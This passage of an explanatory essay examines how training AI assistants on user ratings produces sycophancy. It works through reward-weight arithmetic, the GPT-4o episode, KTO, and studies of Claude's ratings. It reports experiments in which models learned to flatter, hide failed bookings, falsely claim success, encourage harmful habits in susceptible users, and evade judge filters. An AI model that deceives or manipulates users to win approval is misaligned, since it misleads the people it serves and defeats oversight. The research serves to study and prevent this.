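total reward = main reward + w × user reward

Here w is the weight of the user reward. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest reply gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from the user reward, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 from the main reward and 0.9 from the user reward.

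| Weight w | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

The honest reply scores 0.4 higher than the flattering one on the main reward and 0.7 lower on the user reward. The flattering reply therefore gets the higher total once w passes 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, even though the main reward has not changed. At that point the user reward makes up only 36% of the total weight.

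Testing changes one at a time can miss the problem, as the same example shows. Suppose OpenAI had made two changes, each of which favoured flattery as much as a user signal with a weight of 0.3. With either change alone, the honest reply would score higher, by 1.06 to 0.87. With both, the effective weight would be 0.6 and the flattering reply would score higher. OpenAI has not published its weights, and new memory features may not affect the reward so simply, but its description of changes that "looked beneficial individually" fits this pattern.

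The weight on user reactions at which flattery earns more total reward than honesty also varies by request. If an honest opinion of a poem earns only 0.1 more of the main reward than a flattering one, instead of 0.4, that weight is 0.14. A wrong answer to a sum might lose so much of the main reward that no realistic weight could make up for it. As the weight rises, flattery should therefore appear first in feedback on people's work and in personal advice, where standard tests of mathematics and coding would not reveal it.

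Meta's method differed slightly because it applied each of its three rewards to a separate set of prompts instead of adding them up for one reply. The weights controlled how much each goal influenced training, and the goals competed in a similar way. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted mixture with a constraint, so that the assistant earns the heart reward only if its reply is helpful enough. In the example, a minimum main reward of 0.9 would exclude the flattering reply whatever the value of w. The constraint fails if the main reward doesn't detect flattery. A more skilfully flattering reply that scored 0.95 would pass, and the user reward would then favour it over the honest reply.

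### Flattery that people enjoy

Thumbs-down ratings didn't protect ChatGPT's users from flattery. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people who enjoy flattery don't press thumbs-down on it, and people who receive honest criticism sometimes do. The table uses invented numbers for an assistant that gives 10,000 honest replies and 10,000 flattering ones to people with weak business plans.

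| | Honest | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 60 | 150 |
| Thumbs-down | 40 | 5 |
| Score: ups minus downs | +20 | +145 |
| Score: downs only | −40 | −5 |
| Score: ups minus ten times downs | −340 | +100 |

Flattering replies score higher than honest ones under all three scoring rules. Dropping the thumbs-up data doesn't change this, because the honest replies still draw eight times as many complaints. Making each thumbs-down count ten times as much widens the gap from 125 points to 440. The thumbs-down data would help only if more people objected to the flattery than to the honesty.

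Many people did object publicly to HH after its release. The A/B test may have been too small to include many of them, or people who post about AI may be unusually sensitive to flattery. Users may also enjoy compliments at first and become irritated only after many of them, so ratings of single replies in a short test could miss much of the annoyance. Considering long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI has promised to do, would help with users who grow tired of flattery.

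Measuring retention would not help users who keep coming back to a chatbot because it agrees with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters did not attribute these cases to HH, which was available for only a few days, but they describe some users who returned daily, for many hours at a time, to a chatbot that agreed with everything. A company would count these users as retained. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but either way, frequent use is weak evidence that an assistant is good for someone.

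### How much to blame the thumbs

OpenAI pointed to several changes acting together as the cause of the sycophancy, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams identified one cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. The version OpenAI restored, called GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic, which counts against a single cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. If the additional thumbs signal arrived only with HH, as OpenAI's account implies, something else had already made GG sycophantic.

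Some critics think companies should keep users' approval out of the reward altogether. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, called the use of any thumbs-up data risky. Emmett Shear, who briefly led OpenAI in 2023, argued that a model trained on test scores may cheat on the test, whereas one trained on users' reactions will look for weaknesses in people's minds. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as replies that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable". On this view, giving approval less weight only slows the growth of sycophancy, because a more capable model will find subtler ways to please.

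However, a company that stopped using thumbs ratings could still have a sycophantic assistant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of models. The largest increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies before any reinforcement learning. Those replies may contain flattery, because people or earlier models wrote them to please. Even before this training, models gave up correct answers at a high rate. The GPT-4o update may still have increased sycophancy, since a reward can amplify a tendency that began earlier.

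Critics had a stronger case about the missing test. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by requesting feedback on arguments, poems and mathematics, with and without a statement of what the user thought of the passage. The assistants consistently changed their feedback on the same passage to suit the user's stated view. The researchers released their code and data, so OpenAI could have run a similar check on HH. That might have produced a measure of what made the testers uneasy, which OpenAI could have weighed against the A/B results.

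### Sycophancy scores and flagged conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in the training reward for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In the business-plan example, suppose the flattering reply has a sycophancy score of 0.8 and the honest one 0.1, and training subtracts these from the totals. Without the user signal, the honest reply's lead grows from 0.4 to 1.1, so the flattering reply wins only if w exceeds 1.57 instead of 0.57. If the score detects the flattery, a company can keep learning from users' ratings with less risk.

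On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. If the measurements used the same kind of scoring as the training, they may overstate the improvement, because the model would also have learned to avoid replies that were wrongly scored as sycophantic. But the A/B test figures come from a random sample of replies, including those that no user rated.

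The change was unpopular with some users, who found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT now lets people choose among several personalities. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

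OpenAI still draws on users' reactions. The part of GPT-5 that chooses which model answers a request learns partly from how often users prefer each model's replies. Release notes for a March 2026 update describe changes to tone and conversational flow that reflect user feedback. When OpenAI updated the default model again in May, a research lead said it was less sycophantic, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*.

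A more cautious use of negative feedback is to select test cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a set of conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. New models answer the same requests, and a language model with web access checks their claims. Because the checker judges the answers instead of the user, a model gains nothing by being agreeable. One of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2026 made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on this set than GPT-5.5 Instant, and the other made about 30% fewer. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant had made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on flagged conversations.

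These figures probably favour new models slightly, because the set consists of requests on which older models had failed. The set also contains only errors that users noticed and minded. Someone who was delighted to hear that a bad business plan was brilliant would not have flagged the conversation, so examples for a test of flattery have to come from another source.

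## Simulated users: what a model learns when ratings are its only goal

Meta and OpenAI combined users' reactions with other rewards, so their results don't show what a model would learn from reactions alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Liu, Zhang and Choi also used on complaints from WildChat and LMSYS. The models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage harmful habits.

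### Learning from one rating at a time

A thumbs-down comes without a second reply to compare, so Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a method in *KTO* that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each reply. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

KTO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. For each rated reply, it measures how much more or less likely the reply has become:

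shift = log (probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the reference model)

It then turns the shift into a score between 0 and 1:

score of a liked reply = σ(β × (shift − baseline))

score of a disliked reply = σ(β × (baseline − shift))

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 at zero and levels off towards 0 and 1. The constant β sets how quickly it levels off. The baseline estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. Training minimises the weighted average of 1 − score, so it makes liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely.

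Suppose β is 1 and the baseline is 0. A liked reply starts with a score of 0.5. The score rises to 0.67 if training makes the reply twice as likely, and to 0.8 if training makes it four times as likely. A disliked reply reaches 0.67 when it becomes half as likely. If the baseline rises to log 2 because the model has drifted a long way, the liked reply that became twice as likely scores 0.5 again. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes liked replies, because changing everything at once doesn't improve the score.

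Once a liked reply has become 99 times as likely as it was, its score is 0.99 and hardly changes. A disliked reply that has become 99 times as likely scores 0.01, which also hardly changes. KTO therefore nearly ignores the easiest and hardest examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this helps when a hard example is mislabelled, such as by an accidental press, but that KTO may also ignore hard examples that the model needs to learn from.

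The weights can make up for an imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users press thumbs-up three times as often as thumbs-down, the researchers' rough rule is to give each thumbs-down two to three times the weight of a thumbs-up.

KTO matched or beat DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs of replies, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The KTO model's replies still beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. But these datasets were not thumbs ratings that users had volunteered, so the tests don't show how well KTO works under the selection effects in real thumbs ratings. Researchers still use KTO. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, adapts it to make reasoning models more factual.

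### What a thumbs-down leaves open

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so making one reply less likely makes others more likely, but a thumbs-down doesn't indicate which ones. Suppose a model that is asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney 60% of the time, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 10%. If a thumbs-down halves Sydney's share and the other answers gain in proportion to their own, Canberra rises to 52.5% and Melbourne to 17.5%. The model improves mainly because it already favoured Canberra over Melbourne.

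*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes an earlier analysis in which lowering the probability of one reply mostly raises the probability of options that were already likely. It adds that this effect can't fully explain why training sometimes makes even preferred replies less likely.

When a model already knows a lot, negative examples alone can teach it well. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, had two small models attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times and trained them only on the wrong answers. This often worked as well as standard methods that also use the right answers. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.0% of test problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% when trained with a standard method. Training it only on right answers brought no improvement.

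A program had checked that the wrong answers in that experiment were wrong, but a thumbs-down doesn't guarantee that an answer is wrong. The most useful negative examples may also be rare among answers that get a thumbs-down. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during one phase of training, a negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as a positive one, and that plausible but incorrect answers were the most effective. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Users are least likely to notice plausible errors, so few of these errors will get a thumbs-down.

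Training that only makes rejected replies less likely can also ruin a model, because nothing limits how far the training goes. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, found that this training was stable only with a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model. With that penalty, Google's small Gemma 2B model learned from rejected replies alone, though it learned faster from rejected and accepted replies together.

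How negative examples affect a model depends on the rest of its training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether each training step moved a model towards the replies it gave at the end of training. With negative examples alone, the steps consistently moved the model towards those replies, although the data "specifies no learning target". In DPO, which also uses positive examples, the negative ones had this effect only late in training and only on prompts unlike those in the training data. In reinforcement learning, they mainly counteracted the positive examples, which may help a model keep trying alternatives.

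### Repeated rounds of ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by a language model, usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The simulated users were bad at giving occasional thumbs ratings when asked, so the researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, or ten of each in every 160. They trained the model on these conversations with KTO and began the next round with the new version.

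| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

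Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

### How users punished bad news

In the booking setting, a user asks for something like three tickets to a musical. The assistant sends the request to a booking tool, which returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant reports the error, the user tends to give a low rating.

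A thumbs-down is a natural reaction to not getting the tickets. But the assistant can't repair the booking tool, and training can change only what the assistant writes, so the rating makes the honest report less likely. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that a thumbs-down halves the probability of the honest reply and that the probabilities of the other replies rise in proportion.

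| Reply after the error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "The booking failed" | 90% | 45% |
| "Could you give me a few more details?" | 6% | 33% |
| "Are you sure you want to go?" | 3% | 16.5% |
| "Your tickets are booked" | 1% | 5.5% |

In the example about Australia, the thumbs-down moved probability towards a correct answer, but here the other replies all conceal the error, so any of them is worse than the one the user rejected. Thumbs-up ratings then favour whichever reply pleases the user most. The model in the experiment learned all three ways of evading the error, which were to claim that bookings had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, and to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

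The model would only have learned the same thing from more ratings of this kind. The information needed to correct the model's behavior was in the tool's error message, which a program could compare with what the assistant told the user.

The dishonesty also spread beyond the setting where it had earned good ratings. A model trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings too.

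### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies. The researchers then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Susceptible users, described in background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. The other users, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating almost everyone else properly.

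This would barely show in average ratings. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 8 and sound advice 3, while everyone else does the reverse. An assistant that always gives sound advice averages 7.9, and one that gives each group the response it prefers averages 8.

The model could identify susceptible users even without a description of them as gullible. In follow-up tests, half the users were susceptible. When the only clue was whether a user's favourite colour was red or blue, the model learned to use it. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others.

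The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which came partly from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible showed no difference from the original. General tests like these can detect flattery aimed at everyone, but they may contain none of the cues that trigger harmful behaviour towards a few users.

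### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded the problem was solved.

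They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a detailed list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool and that hiding errors was deceptive. Like a thumbs-down, filtering ruled out one reply without making the honest one more rewarding.

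The judge did better in the therapy and politics settings, where the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful. But the model could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. Even after a filter removes the worst examples, the milder ones can be enough for a model to learn which behavior earns better ratings.

### Ratings designed to be exploitable

One could object that the researchers built the result into the experiment. The booking tool always failed, users in the advice setting had a good experience if they took the risk, and the simulated users rewarded the behaviour the researchers were looking for.

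Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the design are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They consider the ratings plausible for at least a minority of users, and the 2% result suggests that a small minority is enough for manipulation to emerge.

The reply is most convincing for bookings. A lie about a tool users can't see can fool anyone, so the result doesn't require gullible users. Real people showed a similar preference in the study by Nahar and colleagues, where participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers.

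The evidence is weaker for the therapy setting. The simulated users there were consistent, and the researchers had a rating for every conversation. A million real sessions would include 20,000 with susceptible users, but at Yuanbao's rate of one dislike per 615 sessions, those users would give only about 33 dislikes. Thumbs-up ratings would add to that, but the experiment can't show whether so few examples would teach a model to single these users out. In most settings, the same small model played the assistant and the user, so the assistant may have learned some weaknesses of the simulator that people don't share. Measuring how often people approve of harmful conversations would require real ratings, such as those from Claude's users.

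Real users may also rate dishonestly, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback can spread false information through a model's replies.

### Later tests with real people

The models in the 2024 experiments were small and are now old, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often a current assistant would manipulate anyone. Later work tested the underlying mechanism on people, though with models of the same generation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used ratings from simulated customers to train two versions of a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer found out whether the product met their needs.

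The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the assistant about it. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the study counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
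|---|---|---|
| Participants' first rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The versions got almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the one that served people better. The study didn't include the assistant as it was before training, so it can't show how much of the regret came from training on immediate ratings.

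*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison without human participants, using models from the same project. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the assistant falsely claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate ratings and 67.9% after. When the assistant had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model treated as true. They concluded that training had made it less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. This closely resembles the booking result, but it doesn't independently confirm the shopping study, since the models are the same.

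Delayed ratings would remove the reward for claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, because the user would discover there were no tickets. But they might not stop the assistant from talking people out of booking. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. A user who gave up on a trip would likewise never find out that the booking had failed.

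## Claude: conversations that users approve of and that may harm them

Real users also approve of some conversations that may harm them, according to ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, used a language model to classify 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Conversations that could mislead users or make their decisions for them were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

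### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

Anthropic explains the three risks with the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead the person about their chances in other work, distorting a belief. It might lead them to put pay above the creative fulfilment they care about more, distorting a value judgement. Or it might write a cover letter that stresses qualifications the person has doubts about. Sending that letter unchanged would be a distorted action, one that doesn't fit the person's own values.

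The classifier rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives typical cases at the upper two levels.

| Risk | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude repeatedly treats ordinary forgetfulness as a sign of ADHD | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly lets Claude decide who is right and wrong | The user trusts only Claude's moral judgement |
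| Distorted actions | The user regularly asks Claude what to do about important matters | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

These levels describe the potential for harm, not harm itself. The researchers compare Claude to a doctor, who controls what treatment patients get and much of what they know about their illness, but may use that power well. Likewise, a message Claude writes to a user's sister may be just what the user wanted to tell her.

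To find out how common the risks are, the researchers also classified 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not users had rated them. About one in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. They found signs of actual harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and actions in 0.018% (about 270), but no case of a distorted value judgement.

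The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude. They could also be lower. A reader commenting on the study's announcement, *disempowerment patterns in real world ai usage*, suggested that false alarms alone might exceed rates this small. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, the measured rate would be 0.05% even if nobody had come to harm. The researchers compared the classifier's ratings with one person's labels for 50 conversations. The ratings matched the labels 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time, but 50 conversations are far too few to rule out an error rate of one in 2,000.

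### How users rated these conversations

Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks. This was true in every subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal advice more generously than faulty code.

When harm seemed to have occurred, ratings were well below average for distorted value judgements and actions, but above average for false beliefs. Many users whose actions were distorted had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, in some cases immediately. Most users with false beliefs showed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

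These descriptions come from Claude's summaries of groups of similar conversations, because the researchers did not read the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such summaries sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems.

The differences in ratings also result partly from how the study identifies harm. Regret is one of the main signs of a distorted action, and people who regret following Claude's advice are naturally more likely to press thumbs-down. One sign of a false belief is a user telling Claude that it has opened their eyes, and people who feel that way are likely to press thumbs-up.

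The rating of potential harm depends partly on the user's attitude. The classifier's instructions for distorted beliefs allow the severe level only for users who rarely or never question what Claude tells them. People who argue with Claude are therefore less likely to appear in the high-risk group, and they are probably also less likely to approve of the conversation. Some of the extra approval may come from this rule rather than from users liking distortion.

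The low ratings for distorted value judgements are the least certain result. The researchers tested their classifiers for actual harm on a handful of genuine examples of false beliefs and distorted actions, but they could find no genuine examples of distorted value judgements, so they could not check whether the classifier recognised such cases correctly.

### Harm that nobody has noticed yet

Users can report only the harm they have noticed by the time they rate a conversation. Suppose Claude writes a harsh message for each of 1,000 users to send to a relative. At first, 30 users press thumbs-up because they like the wording, and two press thumbs-down. A week later, 400 of the 1,000 regret sending the message, but only five of them reopen the conversation to press thumbs-down. Of the 37 ratings, 30 would then be favourable, or 81%, which is slightly above Claude's average, even though 40%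 of the users regret sending the message.

The five late presses are valuable because they identify real harm. But a training method that counted every press equally would still train the model to write more harsh messages. False beliefs are even harder to detect, because a user who still believes that a colleague is spying on them has no reason to reopen the conversation.

The Claude ratings can't show how often this happens. People chose whether to rate, and they may have mainly rated conversations that were unusually good or bad. The study also links each rating to the whole conversation up to that point, so a user may have approved of a recipe in the last reply while the classifier flagged a diagnosis twenty messages earlier. Users also didn't rate alternative replies, so those who gave a thumbs-up to a reply that took their side might have liked a more careful one just as much.

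Trends are also hard to interpret because users choose which conversations to rate. Among rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common during the study, especially from about June 2025. One possible reason is that Claude got better at basic tasks, so fewer people complained about failures. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 250 complaints about bad code disappear, the risky share rises from 2% to 2.7% although nobody uses Claude differently. Coding did become a smaller part of the ratings, but that can't be the whole explanation, because risky conversations also became more common within the personal subjects where they occur most.

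### Whether a reward model favours risky replies

Assistants usually learn from a reward model's scores rather than directly from thumbs ratings, so the researchers also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would encourage risky ones.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended by inviting a risky reply, for example with a request to be told what to do. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a smaller model instructed to validate users and give them orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which were risky.

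The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose half of all replies are risky. If the reward model's scores don't depend on risk, the chosen reply will be risky half the time, however large N is. If it always scores safe replies higher, the chosen reply will be risky only when all N are, which happens one time in 16 with four replies. Increasing N therefore shows what training with the reward model would encourage.

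Using Anthropic's reward model to choose replies did not much change the share that were risky. That is better than the thumbs ratings alone would suggest, but the reward model still gave users little protection.

The published examples raise doubts about whether "risky" was the right word. In one, a tired user with a report due hasn't eaten by the afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The reply that the judge counted as risky tells the user to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The alternative reply gives much the same advice but ends by asking what seems more doable. The reward model scored the risky reply at 0.84 and the alternative at −0.14. Many people would also prefer the risky reply, since the user had asked for a decision and little was at stake. The researchers acknowledge that the judge was noisy and sometimes judged replies with identical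 advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "you know best". The test may therefore have measured how deferential the replies were more than how harmful.

### Experiments that compare two replies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, provide the comparison that the Claude ratings lack. They randomly gave people either a sycophantic reply or a more critical one and asked everyone for an opinion, so the results don't depend on who chooses to give feedback.

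The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from people whom other members had judged to be in the wrong. The models approved of the behaviour in 51% of cases. The approval could be subtle. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

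The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the forum and read one reply. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the answers of people who got the sycophantic version differed from those of the others, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

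| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, by 0.64 points in the first of these experiments and 0.46 points in the live chat, or about 9% in both (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on these ratings would have made its assistant more sycophantic.

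People considered the sycophantic and critical assistants equally objective, so they apparently didn't recognise the flattery as bias. In the experiment with human and AI labels, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Neither the label nor the tone of the reply, warm or neutral, significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant that dropped its gushing tone might therefore get fewer complaints about flattery while distorting people's judgement just as much.

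The evidence of harm is strongest for the imagined dilemmas, where forum members had agreed that the person was in the wrong. In the live chats, nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured participants' intentions straight after one conversation, so they don't show how many relationships suffered or whether participants changed their minds the next day.

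### Asking again a few days later

Later ratings would capture some of the harm that immediate ones miss. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to rate their conversations with language models and then rate them again later. In interviews, some participants said they had changed a rating after trying the advice, and others after checking it with another model, a website or a person. Sometimes a chance reminder, such as a message from a colleague, made them think again about an old reply. The clearest change was in how much they trusted the replies.

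Only 71 of the study's 182 conversations received both ratings, so delayed ratings have their own selection effect. People who stopped using an assistant because its advice went badly may be the least likely to answer. The changes were also concentrated in certain conversations. A company could therefore limit follow-up questions to a random sample of users whose conversations were likely to have consequences, such as those in which the assistant wrote a message to a partner or recommended a purchase.

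How much a delay helps depends on whether users later discover the mistake. Buyers in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues found out whether their television had the feature they needed, but people who receive personal advice often can't check it in this way. Someone who leaves a partner after Claude calls the partner manipulative will never see how the relationship would have gone, and may grow more certain of the decision with time.

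A sycophantic reply can also make its mistake harder for the user to discover. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic assistant was less likely than the critical one to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view, and left users less willing to make amends. Users then have fewer chances to hear the other side, which might have changed their rating of the reply.

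## How an assistant should weigh a thumbs-down against its other objectives

Since later ratings can't fully replace immediate ones, a company has to decide what a thumbs-down should change when it arrives. Suppose someone with flu tells an assistant that they plan to treat it with antibiotics left over from last year. The assistant replies, "No. Antibiotics don't work on flu." The reply is correct, because antibiotics act on bacteria and a virus causes flu, but it is blunt, and the user presses thumbs-down.

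The company has four main options. It can give users' ratings some weight in the training reward. It can count those ratings only for replies that meet a standard of accuracy and safety. It can treat a thumbs-down as a reason to check the reply, but never as a reward or penalty. Or it can change how the assistant talks only to the user who gave the rating.

### Ratings inside the reward

Meta and OpenAI both gave users' reactions some weight in 2025. As in the business-plan example, the total reward is the main reward plus w times the user reward. The main reward covers accuracy, safety and helpfulness. The user reward is a score between 0 and 1 that predicts how well users will receive a reply, so replies that are likely to get a thumbs-down receive low scores. The best argument for including it is that two accurate replies may get the same main reward even though most people would much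 rather read one of them.

The table gives invented scores for four possible replies to the user with flu. The last column applies a minimum standard, explained below.

| Reply | Main reward | User reward | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 1, with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Kind correction with an explanation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
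| "Everyone is different, so do what feels right" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| "Good idea, that should clear it up" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

With a weight of 0.5, the kind correction scores highest, and users' ratings have improved the assistant's manner without changing the fact it gives. The evasive reply overtakes the kind correction once the weight passes 0.67, and it scores highest at a weight of 1. The false reply doesn't overtake the kind correction until the weight passes 2.25. A company that checked only for false statements could miss the shift to evasion, because the evasive reply contains almost no claims.

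A minimum standard, such as Han and colleagues suggested for heart reactions, prevents this by counting the user reward only if the reply is good enough without it:

total reward = main reward + w × user reward, if the main reward is at least the minimum

total reward = main reward, otherwise

With a minimum of 0.9, the evasive reply and the false one get nothing for pleasing the user, and the kind correction scores highest whatever the weight. The company therefore doesn't have to find the exact weight.

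The constraint can backfire if a thumbs-down counts as a penalty. Suppose the user reward runs from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, so that every score in the third column falls by 1. With w = 1, the blunt correction now totals 0.2 and the kind one 0.6. The evasive reply fails the standard, so the penalty doesn't apply and its total stays at 0.8, the highest score. The assistant would learn to fall just short of the standard whenever the truth was unwelcome. To avoid this, developers can keep the user reward from going below zero, or score every reply that fails the standard below the lowest score a passing reply can get.

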